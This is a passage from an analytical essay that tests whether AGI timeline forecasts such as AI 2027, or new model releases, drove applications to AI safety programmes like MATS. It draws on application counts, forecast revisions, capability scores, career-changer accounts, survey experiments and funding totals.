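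Missing out on a place does not always keep someone out of the field either. MATS asked its summer 2023 scholars what they might have done without the programme, and let them choose more than one answer. Half chose independent research, 46% chose studying on their own, and 41% chose working at a technology company. These are the successful applicants, who probably had better alternatives than the people MATS turned down. But many of them would have worked on AI safety anyway, and the place at MATS only changed how they spent the summer.

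#### Does a larger pool mean better fellows?

Even if the number of places stayed the same, a larger pool of applicants would change who got them. To estimate the gain under generous assumptions, suppose that ability follows the same bell curve in every pool and that MATS can measure it perfectly. The best 98 of 461 applicants would then be, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The best 98 of 1,184 would be 1.8 above it, and the best 98 of 1,454 would be 1.9 above it. Because the pool was already large, the few hundred extra applicants between the summers of 2024 and 2025 would have raised the average ability of those selected by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

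The newcomers may differ from earlier fellows, however. Kidd reported that fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, judging by mentors' ratings, coding tests and the jobs they found afterwards. One commenter on his post said that the typical participant had been getting worse for several rounds, and that half of participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Another commenter, who had attended in both 2023 and 2025, thought that quality had slipped slightly, though the 2023 group had more very incompetent people. This commenter also said that most of the 2025 fellows were very concerned about existential risk.

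One reader of the post suggested that the first rounds attracted people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that once those people had applied, each larger group was bound to contain a smaller share of them. This would happen in any growing field, whether or not a forecast or a new model had suddenly drawn in outsiders, so the change in who attends does not favour either account.

More applicants might also persuade funders to pay for more places, in which case the limit is less fixed than it seems. But those places would still need managers, and training managers takes longer than two or three application rounds.

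### A book without a date

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but they do not predict when someone will build one. Their case for worrying is therefore the same whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045, which makes the book a useful contrast to AI 2027.

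The book already had an audience inside the field before it came out. The commenter who attended MATS twice polled the summer 2025 fellows, and a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered it. People who pre-order a book on this subject were probably worried already, so the poll is weak evidence about whether the book persuaded anyone new. It does suggest that a good number of the fellows who arrived just after AI 2027 were interested in the older argument that AI is dangerous, which doesn't depend on predicting a date.

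The book appeared too late to affect the summer 2025 applications. It could have affected the next ones, and 80,000 Hours extended its reach with a film about it. Publicity was therefore growing for an argument that included no predicted date, in the same autumn that forecasters were moving their predictions later. Someone who applied for a fellowship that October could have had a new reason to worry about AI while expecting it to arrive later.

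## What happened to applications when forecasts lengthened and then shortened

From the summer of 2025 until the following January, forecasters moved their dates for AGI later while AI companies kept releasing better models. By April 2026, some forecasters had moved their dates part of the way back. If forecasts alone can bring people into safety work, applications should have fallen when the dates moved later. This test depends heavily on applications to MATS, because 80,000 Hours' series of applications for advice stops at 2024 and the growth rate quoted for BlueDot's courses covers a whole year.

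### Later dates, then earlier ones

During 2025, the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved 28 months later, from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin thought this was a fair reflection of the mood in the industry.

The AI 2027 writers changed their forecasts by about as much or more. The medians below come from the AI Futures Project, except for the April 2026 dates, which are approximate and based on the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported that month. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

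| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The episode is useful because some of the lengthening had little to do with the quality of new models. Lifland lengthened his forecast in July 2025 partly because of corrections to errors in the timelines model, and partly because a randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The group's new forecasting model, published on 31 December, accounted for improvements getting harder to find as AI advances, which the old model had left out. Wiblin says this alone added one to two years.

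Other reasons concerned the models. Wiblin cites an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as training a model to predict text. Models were also getting more impressive in demonstrations without changing most workplaces much. Another reason was the cost of having models think for longer, though Wiblin had partly withdrawn that argument by July 2026. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had found that the cost of completing a task with AI stayed at around 3% of the cost of using a person, even as the tasks got longer.

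In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on a well-known coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with their prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or somewhat later if computing power grew more slowly.

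Two months later the forecasts shortened. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's newer results, including those for Claude Opus 4.6, that time horizons were doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. A commenter on the post pointed out that the new dates fell between the original ones and those of late 2025.

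The AI Futures Project's August update moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that real progress was at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Neither figure is fully comparable with earlier ones. The dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they no longer allow for a government slowdown. The pace estimate excludes the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which the group had dropped from its grading.

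Only the lengthening in late 2025 offers much of a test of whether forecasts affected applications, because it came partly from forecasters correcting their own arithmetic. When they shortened their forecasts in the spring of 2026, they were responding to new models, so a rise in applications after that could come from either the models or the forecasts.

Published forecasts also lagged behind changes in opinion. Programmers changed their minds about AI agents in December 2025, while the AI 2027 team was still lengthening its timelines, and Kokotajlo's median forecast reached its latest date in January 2026. Wiblin recorded his explanation of the long timelines on 29 January and later called it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". By July he had shortened his own timelines by about a year, which he thought typical of people who follow the subject closely. He still considered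 a slower path, into the mid-2030s, a real possibility.

### Did the models really keep improving?

They did over the whole period, though not every month. The best single check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure whose growth sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length.

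| Model | Release date | Score | Points gained on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
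| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |

The record score on the index rose by only 0.3 points in the more than three months between GPT-5 in August and Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November. At 14 points a year, it should have risen by about four. People who felt that autumn that AI had stalled therefore had some reason to. But records rise in steps, and there was an equally long gap between o1 and the next record-holder the previous winter. Each score also has a margin of error of two or three points. By 11 December the index was back on trend, having grown at a rate of almost 15 points a year since GPT-5.

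Epoch AI's other analyses agree that progress sped up but differ on how much. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, before any reasoning model came out, and finds that the index grew almost twice as fast afterwards. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of ability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 150.0 on the index but were received very differently. The claim that releases drove applications can therefore mean two things. If people respond to measured ability, applications should have risen fairly steadily across the autumn and winter. If they respond to what they notice, applications should have been weak in the autumn and strong from December, which would look much like a fall and recovery caused by forecasts.

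### Predictions for the winter round

MATS held one round of applications while the forecasts were lengthening, for its winter 2025–26 programme. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects information about the field, lists the deadline as 12 September 2025, but that may have applied only to applicants for Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection on an earlier schedule. MATS had closed the previous winter's round in early October.

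Winter rounds draw fewer people than summer ones, so the fair comparison is with the winter before, when 878 people applied. Applications grew 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025. The same growth from winter to winter would have produced about 1,080 applications, which is the baseline for judging each explanation.

| Explanation | Prediction for winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Forecasts stand in for releases | A fall back towards 878, or below it |
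| Forecasts amplify releases | Growth, but slower: between 878 and 1,080 |
| Releases do the work alone | About 1,080, or more if newer models impressed people more |
| Growth was already under way | About 1,080 |

MATS reported 1,296 applications for the winter, 48% more than the previous winter. The total was 11% lower than in the summer of 2025, a smaller drop than the 26% between summer and winter the year before. Growth appears to have sped up while forecasters were moving their dates later.

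Applications rose sharply again in the next round. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives 2,203 applications for summer 2026 after removing seven duplicates, 52% more than the previous summer. The deadline was 18 January 2026, when published forecast timelines were close to their longest.

The number is consistent with MATS's other figures. MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7% of applicants, and its advice page, *How to get into MATS*, says that about 4 to 7% of applicants succeed. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme with 120 fellows, which fits 126 offers if a few people declined.

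Repeat applicants and hopeless applications did not account for most of the rise. MATS counted 569 repeat applicants, which leaves more than 1,600 newcomers, more than the total number of applicants the summer before. An automated first screen, meant to remove people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, rejected only about one in ten.

Taken at face value, these two rounds count against the idea that forecasts stood in for releases, because applications should have fallen but rose by about half. They don't support amplification either, because growth didn't slow. The counts are consistent with a trend already under way, if it was steep enough. At Kidd's growth rate of 1.4 to 1.7 times a year, the winter round would have had 1,230 to 1,490 applications and the summer round 2,040 to 2,470. Both actual counts fall inside those ranges, though Kidd probably had some of these rounds in mind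 when he gave the figure.

### MATS changed what it was counting

The summer 2026 figure of 2,203 applicants is much less impressive given how the application form changed. In summer 2025, the form included the mentors' questions, and only 1,454 of the roughly 2,300 people who began an application completed it. For 2026, MATS (2026) told applicants that it had shortened the form and that most people finished in one to two hours. The 2,203 figure includes everyone who completed this short form, but applicants chose mentors only at the third stage, which 804 of them reached.

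So some people who completed applications in 2026 would have given up in 2025. How much this matters depends on how many of the 825 or so who dropped out in 2025 would have finished a shorter form.

| Share of 2025 dropouts who would have finished the short form | Comparable figure for summer 2025 | Growth to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,454 | 52% |
| A quarter | About 1,660 | 33% |
| Half | About 1,870 | 18% |
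| All | About 2,280 | −3% |

If the share was above about 40%, growth between the summers was slower than the previous year's 23%, as amplification predicted. A real fall in applications would require nearly all of the dropouts to have finished, or many people to have applied only because the form was short. That seems unlikely, but the figures don't rule it out. The change of form is therefore enough to change which explanation the result supports.

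MATS also deliberately took in more applicants at the first stage and relied on scoring to cut them down later. The winter round may have a similar problem, because MATS (2026) says in an overview of its selection data that it had already begun to centralise its reviews that winter. There is no sign of a shorter form in that round, so its 48% growth is probably the more reliable of the two figures, although it is measured against a round with unusually few applicants the winter before.

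The programme itself had grown more attractive. It offered 120 places, up from 98, and about 100 mentors, up from 57. Fellows could work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor. There were separate tracks for policy and for computing infrastructure, and more than 400 people included policy and strategy among their options. Pay explains little, since the $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks was only slightly higher per week than the $12,000 MATS paid for a shorter programme in 2025.

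Advertising may also have brought in applicants. On 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, Ha (2025) announced the summer round for MATS on a mailing list for discrete mathematicians and invited readers to leave their details for when applications opened. MATS had already used the same list the previous spring. It also advertised on a mailing list for linguists, and the notes to Kidd's interview with The Cognitive Revolution included a call for "AI builders" to sign up. It is not known how many applicants came from any of these.

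The mix of applicants might have been more informative than the total. If forecasts had been persuading people to apply in place of model releases, any shortfall in late 2025 should have been mostly among people with little experience of the new models. MATS does not report applicants' experience with models. Education might serve as a rough proxy, but the education categories for summer 2026 add up to only 75% of applicants, compared with about 100% in earlier rounds. The apparent fall in the share with doctorates, from 28% to 8%, may therefore just reflect missing data.

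### Opus 4.5 and the delay before people apply

The general application for summer 2026 opened on 16 December, 22 days after Opus 4.5 came out and five days after GPT-5.2, so people were applying after December's excitement about AI. Even a perfectly measured rise in applications would therefore show only that a striking release could outweigh longer forecasts, leaving the effect of longer forecasts on their own unknown.

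It is also unclear which month's opinions are reflected in applications due in January, because someone who decides to change careers may need weeks to apply, or may first spend half a year on an introductory course.

| MATS round and deadline | If people apply a month after changing their minds | If they apply after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26: September or October 2025 | August or September: GPT-5 has just disappointed people | March or April: METR's post and AI 2027 appear |
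| Summer 2026: 18 January 2026 | Mid-December: enthusiasm for Opus 4.5, with forecasts near their latest | Mid-July: the AI 2027 film has just come out |
| Autumn 2026: 7 June 2026 | Early May: forecasters have moved their dates earlier | Early December: Opus 4.5 is two weeks old |

If people took about six months to apply, the growth in the winter round is evidence that the forecasts drew applicants. That round would be the first that readers of AI 2027 could have reached after taking time to prepare, and the summer 2026 round would include the film's first viewers. People put off by October's pessimism would have been missing in about April 2026, two months before the nearest MATS deadline.

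Assuming a one-month delay, the winter round is a reasonable test of how GPT-5's poor reception affected applications. It is a weak test of the effect of longer forecasts, because by September the forecasters had made only part of their eventual revisions. Kokotajlo's median was about a year and a half later than before, and Lifland's was two years later. Most MATS applicants had probably heard about GPT-5, but they were much less likely to know about Lifland's revised median.

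### Who heard that the dates had moved?

A longer forecast can discourage only the people who hear about it. Through most of 2025, the AI 2027 writers announced changes to their forecast in social media posts and comments that mainly reached people already following them. The wider public found out in January 2026, after the group published its new model. The AI Futures Project lists articles in the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Guardian, whose headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

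The forecasters thought those articles exaggerated the change. Several compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a date based on the new model's median, when they should have compared the old median with the new one. Some also implied that the group had once been confident about 2027. A Daily Mirror reader could have concluded that a firm prediction had collapsed, when Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

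Some of the national newspaper coverage of the longer forecasts may well have appeared while MATS applications were open, which makes January 2026 a slightly better test of whether such forecasts discourage applicants than it first appears. Applications still reached a record. But people who had spent December preparing an application were unlikely to abandon it over a headline, and the articles may have reminded other readers that a serious forecaster expected AGI by about 2030.

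Meanwhile, the original dates kept spreading. The AI 2027 film, which tells the 2025 version of the story, gained more than a million views between late December and March. AI 2027 added a paragraph to its foreword in January to explain how uncertain its writers had been, but people who only watched the film would not have seen it. The least expert part of the audience, which is the most likely to rely on forecasts, may never have heard that timelines had lengthened.

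A shift of two or three years in forecasts probably doesn't deter many people who follow the field closely, since they heard about the longer timelines and continued to apply in growing numbers. 80,000 Hours likewise kept its strategy when its own expected date slipped. The application counts are little evidence of how newcomers respond to such shifts.

### The rounds after the forecasts shortened

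Later rounds could have shown how applications responded when forecasts shortened, but the rounds changed too much for a clean comparison. In its selection analysis, completed before the autumn 2026 deadline, MATS expected that round to attract at least as many applicants as the summer one. It was the programme's first autumn cohort, part of a move from two fellowships a year to three, and MATS also added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations (MATS, 2026). More frequent rounds could spread the same applicants across more cohorts, while the new tracks could attract people with no interest in AI timelines.

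The next round, for winter 2027, closed on 6 September 2026. MATS (2026) raised the monthly stipend from $5,000 in the autumn to $6,400 and doubled the maximum computing budget for technical fellows to $16,000 a month. A rise in applications could therefore be due to better pay, the shorter forecasts, the summer's new models or the break-in at Hugging Face, but not to Coxon's resignation, which came two or three days after the deadline.

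## What people who changed careers say moved them

Application counts show how many people tried to enter AI safety work and when, but only the applicants can explain why, and some have done so at length in writing or conversation. In three of the accounts below, the person credits AI 2027, but something else had already made them worried or curious about AI.

### Interviews with experienced professionals

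*AI safety is maturing*, an article on how people without a research background get into the field, drew on eight interviews with organisations. The researchers then did 25 more for a follow-up in 2026. Seven were with people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs, and 18 were with professionals trying to enter AI safety. These professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government, healthcare and technology.

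These professionals said they were concerned about existential and catastrophic risk and wanted to use their experience on something that mattered. Some felt more responsible because they were parents, were well into their careers or worked close to the technology. Five interviewees also said that public discussion of AI risk was reaching people far outside the field, and that job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for meaningful work.

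This list of motives doesn't include any forecast or particular AI model, but the motives could involve either one. "Public discussion" might mean AI 2027, and someone close to the technology may have been alarmed by a new model. The researchers were mainly studying why experienced people struggle to get hired, so they had little reason to record which article or product first worried someone. In a reply to a reader of the first article, they attributed the influx of people after 2022 largely to the public release of language models, but they were commenting on the field's history, not reporting a result of the interviews.

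Most of the 18 came forward because of the first article, so they were probably already following debates about hiring in AI safety. The sample does include people who were struggling, seven of whom felt it was no longer sustainable to keep trying.

#### Job losses

A layoff takes away a person's salary, which is a strong reason not to change careers, but it doesn't give them a new reason to fear AI. Suppose a government lawyer reads AI 2027 in April 2025, worries about it, and applies for a policy fellowship only after losing her job in July. The layoff prompted the application, but AI 2027 may still explain why she applied to an AI safety programme instead of a law firm.

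Layoffs can't explain every career change, since at least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs. Layoffs may also raise the number of applications more than the number of people who care about AI risk, because someone out of work applies for many posts. The organisation that received 670 applications was hiring for a single special projects role. Recruiters described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. But one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage.

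### What surveys have asked

In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 59% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in the movement, more than for any other factor. 80,000 Hours also reports that 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. Respondents could choose as many factors as they liked, and chose nearly four on average. The 59% falls to 53% when the many respondents who came to the survey through 80,000 Hours are excluded.

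The survey predates METR's post and AI 2027, and it covers a movement with many causes besides AI. It still shows how people were joining before 2025, mostly through organisations and people they knew. Repeating the question in 2026 would not isolate the forecasts' effect, because someone who watched the AI 2027 film on 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel could truthfully choose "80,000 Hours" without revealing the forecast's influence.

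MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, mostly from people who had stayed engaged and done well. The most common answers to how the fellowship had helped them were better research or technical skills (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). These answers describe what happened after people arrived. Thirty-three respondents had most recently been in the summer 2025 programme or its extension, so MATS could have asked people who applied in the weeks around the releases of AI 2027 and o3 why they did.

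MATS may already have better evidence than its survey in its summer 2026 applications. The form asked about motivation, and a language model screened the applications, so MATS could easily count how many mention AI 2027, METR or a particular AI model, and compare the share with earlier rounds.

Few surveys cover people who stay out of AI safety work. An older study, *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, asked people why they weren't working on AI safety and what would help. The 89 people from industry who answered the second question were much more likely to be interested in jobs, internships and fellowships than the 31 academics, who were more interested in reading lists and project ideas. People who are already persuaded may therefore be waiting for an opening, in which case another forecast would do little for them.

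*One year of PauseAI UK* claims that as AI improves, the number of people who know the risks and want to act "increases commensurately". This would suggest the releases were the cause, but it is an organiser's belief, not a survey result. About 60 volunteers came to the campaign group's conference in London in June 2025, two months after AI 2027 was published. It was the first PauseAI conference, so there is no earlier attendance figure to compare this with.

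### People who moved without the 2025 forecasts

In May 2023, Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* described Clymer, a young man at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. He saw no point in spending two more years on a diploma when he could help prevent a catastrophe now. "We're just living in a different world now," he said. A colleague in the same office had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so quickly. Both had chosen work over study almost two years before AI 2027 was published.

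Milos Borenovic also left his job in 2023. He was running a financial technology company and had worked with neural networks since about 2005. In BlueDot Impact's podcast interview *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, he recalls that the research paper behind modern language models, and then ChatGPT, gave him an "uncomfortable feeling" about where AI was going. He found a reason for that feeling in YouTube videos on AI safety by Robert Miles, who argues that if a system becomes more capable than people while pursuing a fixed goal, people may be unable to change that goal afterwards.

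Borenovic took BlueDot's courses in 2024 and now works on ways to verify what AI chips are being used for. He thought a catastrophe was very unlikely but bad enough to deserve more work, so his reason for moving was not a high estimate of the danger. He also admits that his company had significant debts and that he was partly glad to leave. If an interviewer had asked him for one reason, he could have named ChatGPT, Miles's videos or his difficult job.

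Two analysts at Bank of America, Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz, give more of the credit to using AI. According to BlueDot Impact's summary of their interview, *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?*, coding assistants convinced them that the technology was "genuinely transformative". They left to start a company that helps insurers price AI risks. Their story shows that using a tool can prompt a move towards safety work, though they also saw a business opportunity. BlueDot chose them for a podcast about people working to make AI go well, so it would not have invited analysts who were equally impressed but stayed at the bank.

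Courses can redirect someone who has already decided to change careers. Paul Davidson spent 18 years as an engineer and product leader, most recently at the travel company Expedia, and began a career change with climate and clean energy in mind. A careers bootcamp and BlueDot's courses left Davidson "increasingly convinced" that AI safety was the better choice.

Counting people hired after AI 2027 came out can also mislead, because they may have decided to change careers before it. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* is by someone who announced a late-career move into reducing existential risk in March 2025, the month before the scenario appeared, and became operations director at MATS on 3 June. The writer credits persistence, new relationships and openness to chance.

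### People who credit AI 2027

The account closest to that of the hypothetical engineer who tried o3-mini comes from someone who did not change jobs. In *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* (2025), a software engineer in Silicon Valley describes two events that "shook my worldview" that spring. The first was GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in which AI writes code, runs it and fixes the errors without a person copying messages back and forth. The engineer had found AI coding neat but limited until then. The second was AI 2027, which made such an impression "because I read it on the heels of being astounded by agent mode".

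By the engineer's own account, the forecast amplified the effect of the product. The scenario also added a sense of speed that the tool could not, and the engineer found it powerful that events moved so fast that "months matter". In December the engineer was still using the scenario to judge whether AI was ahead of schedule or behind, although its writers had by then moved their dates back. That might not have mattered much, since the engineer thought that AGI in 2030, 2035 or even 2040 would still change life profoundly. All this led to a conversation with the engineer's wife about having a plan in case programming skills became worthless, with no mention of safety work.

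The engineer places both events "around March", but AI 2027 came out on 3 April. An error of a few weeks is normal when someone looks back after nine months, but AI 2027 and the full o3 came out so close together that such an error can reverse the order of causes in someone's account.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes moving towards the field after watching the AI 2027 film. In late 2025 she was worried about how AI was changing her work. YouTube recommended the film, she guesses because its algorithm had detected her worry, and she was "immediately gripped by the existential risks mentioned". She read more, took an introductory course on effective altruism, and by the end of it was sure she wanted to work on AI safety.

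If she is right about the algorithm, the film reached her because AI had already unsettled her. This makes the causes hard to separate even in principle. A recommendation system shows forecasts to the people most ready to believe them, so the film's viewers would be more likely than other people to enter safety work even if it had no effect on them. But she also credits the film with teaching her that AI might threaten humanity's existence, which she could not have learned from web design tools. Before that, she had worried about her profession. She doesn't mention the year 2027 as a reason, and her later reasons include the concentration of power and the danger of humanity getting locked into a bad future.

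Karen Maria Alston, a communications strategist in her fifties, has told her story on the Effective Altruism Forum more than once. In one comment, she wrote that she "fell down the rabbit hole by reading AI 2027". In another, she said it started in August 2025 with a YouTube talk by Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, followed by AI 2027, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. When she introduced herself to the forum, she said she had started out curious about AI tools and had become concerned over the previous year.

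All three versions can be true. But a researcher who had only one of them would record the cause as a forecast from the first, a talk from the second, or the tools themselves from the third. Most people tell this kind of story once, so nobody can see how much their account depends on the occasion.

Both women were still looking for paid safety work in the spring of 2026, so they counted only towards the inflow. Marais had spent six months treating her paid work "like a side project" while she redesigned websites for two organisations as a volunteer.

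None of these accounts clearly shows a forecast, rather than the release of a new model, moving someone to change careers. Such cases may be rare by now because so many office workers have used AI. People who took little interest in the new models may also be less likely to write about their careers on forums where most readers follow AI closely.

### Experiments with dates and warnings

Random assignment avoids the problem of worried people seeking out forecasts. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read about AI causing job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that people given earlier dates were generally no more worried about losing jobs to AI. They were also no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three groups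 together were more worried than the control group, so reading about job losses from AI did have some effect.

Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, so the dates were roughly two, six and 36 years away. Even that difference did not change average opinion, and they concluded that beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

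This is evidence against the idea that a nearer date alarms the public, but much weaker evidence about careers. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation, a fairly small shift in the average. But if an early date persuaded one reader in a thousand to change careers, a group of 610 would probably contain one such person or none, and the average would hardly move. The same rate would matter a great deal across an audience as large as AI 2027's. The participants also read about unemployment rather than extinction, and ScienceBlog notes that a single survey could not show how months of exposure to AI might change their views.

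Asking people whether something changed their minds produces more dramatic results. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% said they had become more concerned, though only 21% said they were much more concerned. The material differed from Menon and Zhang's, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Wilson's participants judged their own change of mind just after reading something meant to produce it, and some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Career changers answer much the same question when someone asks what moved them.

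Extinction may also be a poor subject for reaching the general public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The result for children fits the interviewees who mentioned parenthood. Marais started out worried about her own job, but it was existential risk that held her attention.

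An experiment could test whether forecasts amplify the effect of model releases or substitute for it. Researchers would randomly assign people to read AI 2027, use a new model in their own work, do both, or do neither. Recruiting enough people is feasible, since political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in total, in which some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others read about its present harms. With 10,000 engineers in four equal groups, the invented application rates used earlier for the two kinds of effect would give these results.

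| What each group of 2,500 gets | Applicants if the scenario amplifies the model | Applicants if the scenario stands in for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 |
| New model only | 50 | 50 |
| AI 2027 only | 25 | About 63 |
| Both | 100 | About 63 |

Differences this large would be easy to detect. But in reality far fewer than one engineer in a hundred would apply, so the researchers would have to count a smaller step, such as signing up for an introductory course. They would also struggle to find engineers who had not already used a recent model.

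### A better question for application forms

A fellowship could learn more, without running an experiment, by asking both applicants and similar engineers who didn't apply whether they had read AI 2027. Applicants asked what made them apply may name the last thing they read, and their answers leave out everyone who read the same thing and did nothing. If 60% of both groups have read AI 2027, readers were no more likely to apply than non-readers. If 60% of applicants but only 20% of the others have read it, readers were about six times as likely to apply as non-readers, though some of the difference would come from worried people seeking out the scenario.

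A more useful question for applicants would be "In which month did you first seriously consider working on AI safety, and what had you read, watched or used in the weeks before?" They should answer in their own words before seeing any list of suggestions. A follow-up could ask whether they would have applied now, later or not at all without those influences. The month is probably the most valuable part, because people are poor judges of what they would have done but can often check a date against an email or a course registration.

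If enough people said which month they decided to change careers, their answers could separate causes that application deadlines make hard to tell apart. A cluster in April 2025 would fit either AI 2027 or o3. A cluster in the four weeks between the AI 2027 film and GPT-5 would suggest that the forecast moved people. A cluster in December 2025 would suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 did, since forecasters were still pushing their predicted dates later at that point.

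Organisers should hide applicants' answers about what moved them from the people who select fellows. Marais's advisers told her to signal her commitment to the field's concerns, and an applicant given the same advice may mention years of reading about AI risk instead of a YouTube video.

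## Whether money followed the forecasts

Funders leave better records than applicants do, publishing amounts, dates and sometimes reasons. Neither METR's post nor AI 2027 can have influenced decisions they made before March 2025. Funders also pay for the fellowships and salaries that people apply for, so a forecast that persuaded a few large donors could have brought people who never read it into safety work.

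Funding for AI safety has grown. The estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of private funders, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and several of the figures are guesses.

### What a shorter timeline should do to a budget

For a donor who believes that money for safety work stops being useful once AGI arrives, keeping a dollar invested for another year makes sense only if its growth makes up for the chance that AGI comes first. If that chance is the same every year and the donor's median forecast for AGI is *m* years away, the break-even annual return is 2^(1/m) − 1.

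| Median arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival each year | Return that justifies waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 21% | 26% |
| In 5 years | 13% | 15% |
| In 10 years | 7% | 7% |
| In 20 years | 3% | 4% |

If a donor has a 20-year timeline, an ordinary portfolio of shares may grow fast enough to justify waiting to give, but almost no investment grows fast enough on a three-year timeline. A donor with the shorter timeline should also prefer projects that finish quickly and experienced people who need no training.

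Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from about three years away to about five during 2025. That lowered the break-even return from 26% to 15%, which is still more than most investments earn. A donor who had sped up their giving because of AI 2027 therefore had little reason to slow down again, so a lack of cuts that winter is weak evidence against the forecasts' influence.

Timelines alone do not determine whether a donor should give now or wait. Shares in AI companies might grow much faster than 26% a year in exactly the futures where AGI comes soon, so a donor who owns them could expect AGI by 2028 and still keep them. A donor with long timelines could still have reason to give now if other donors are about to become very rich, because money is worth more while organisations are still small than it will be once it is plentiful.

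Short timelines and expected wealth can both speed up giving. Short timelines should mainly speed up spending on AI and favour quick projects, whereas expected wealth should speed up spending on every cause the future donors care about and favour building organisations that can absorb their money.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

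| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (technical research, security and building the field) | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Some of the growth in 2025 began before the forecasts. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them within five months, or more if the applications were good. The $40 million is about a fifth of the year's $183 million increase. The call closed on 15 April, so AI 2027 could have encouraged a few late applicants, but it did not affect the decision to offer the money. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a separate call for better tests of AI capabilities, which was due to close on 1 April, two days before AI 2027 came out. The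 technical call opened after o1 had been released and o3 had been announced, so those models could have influenced it.

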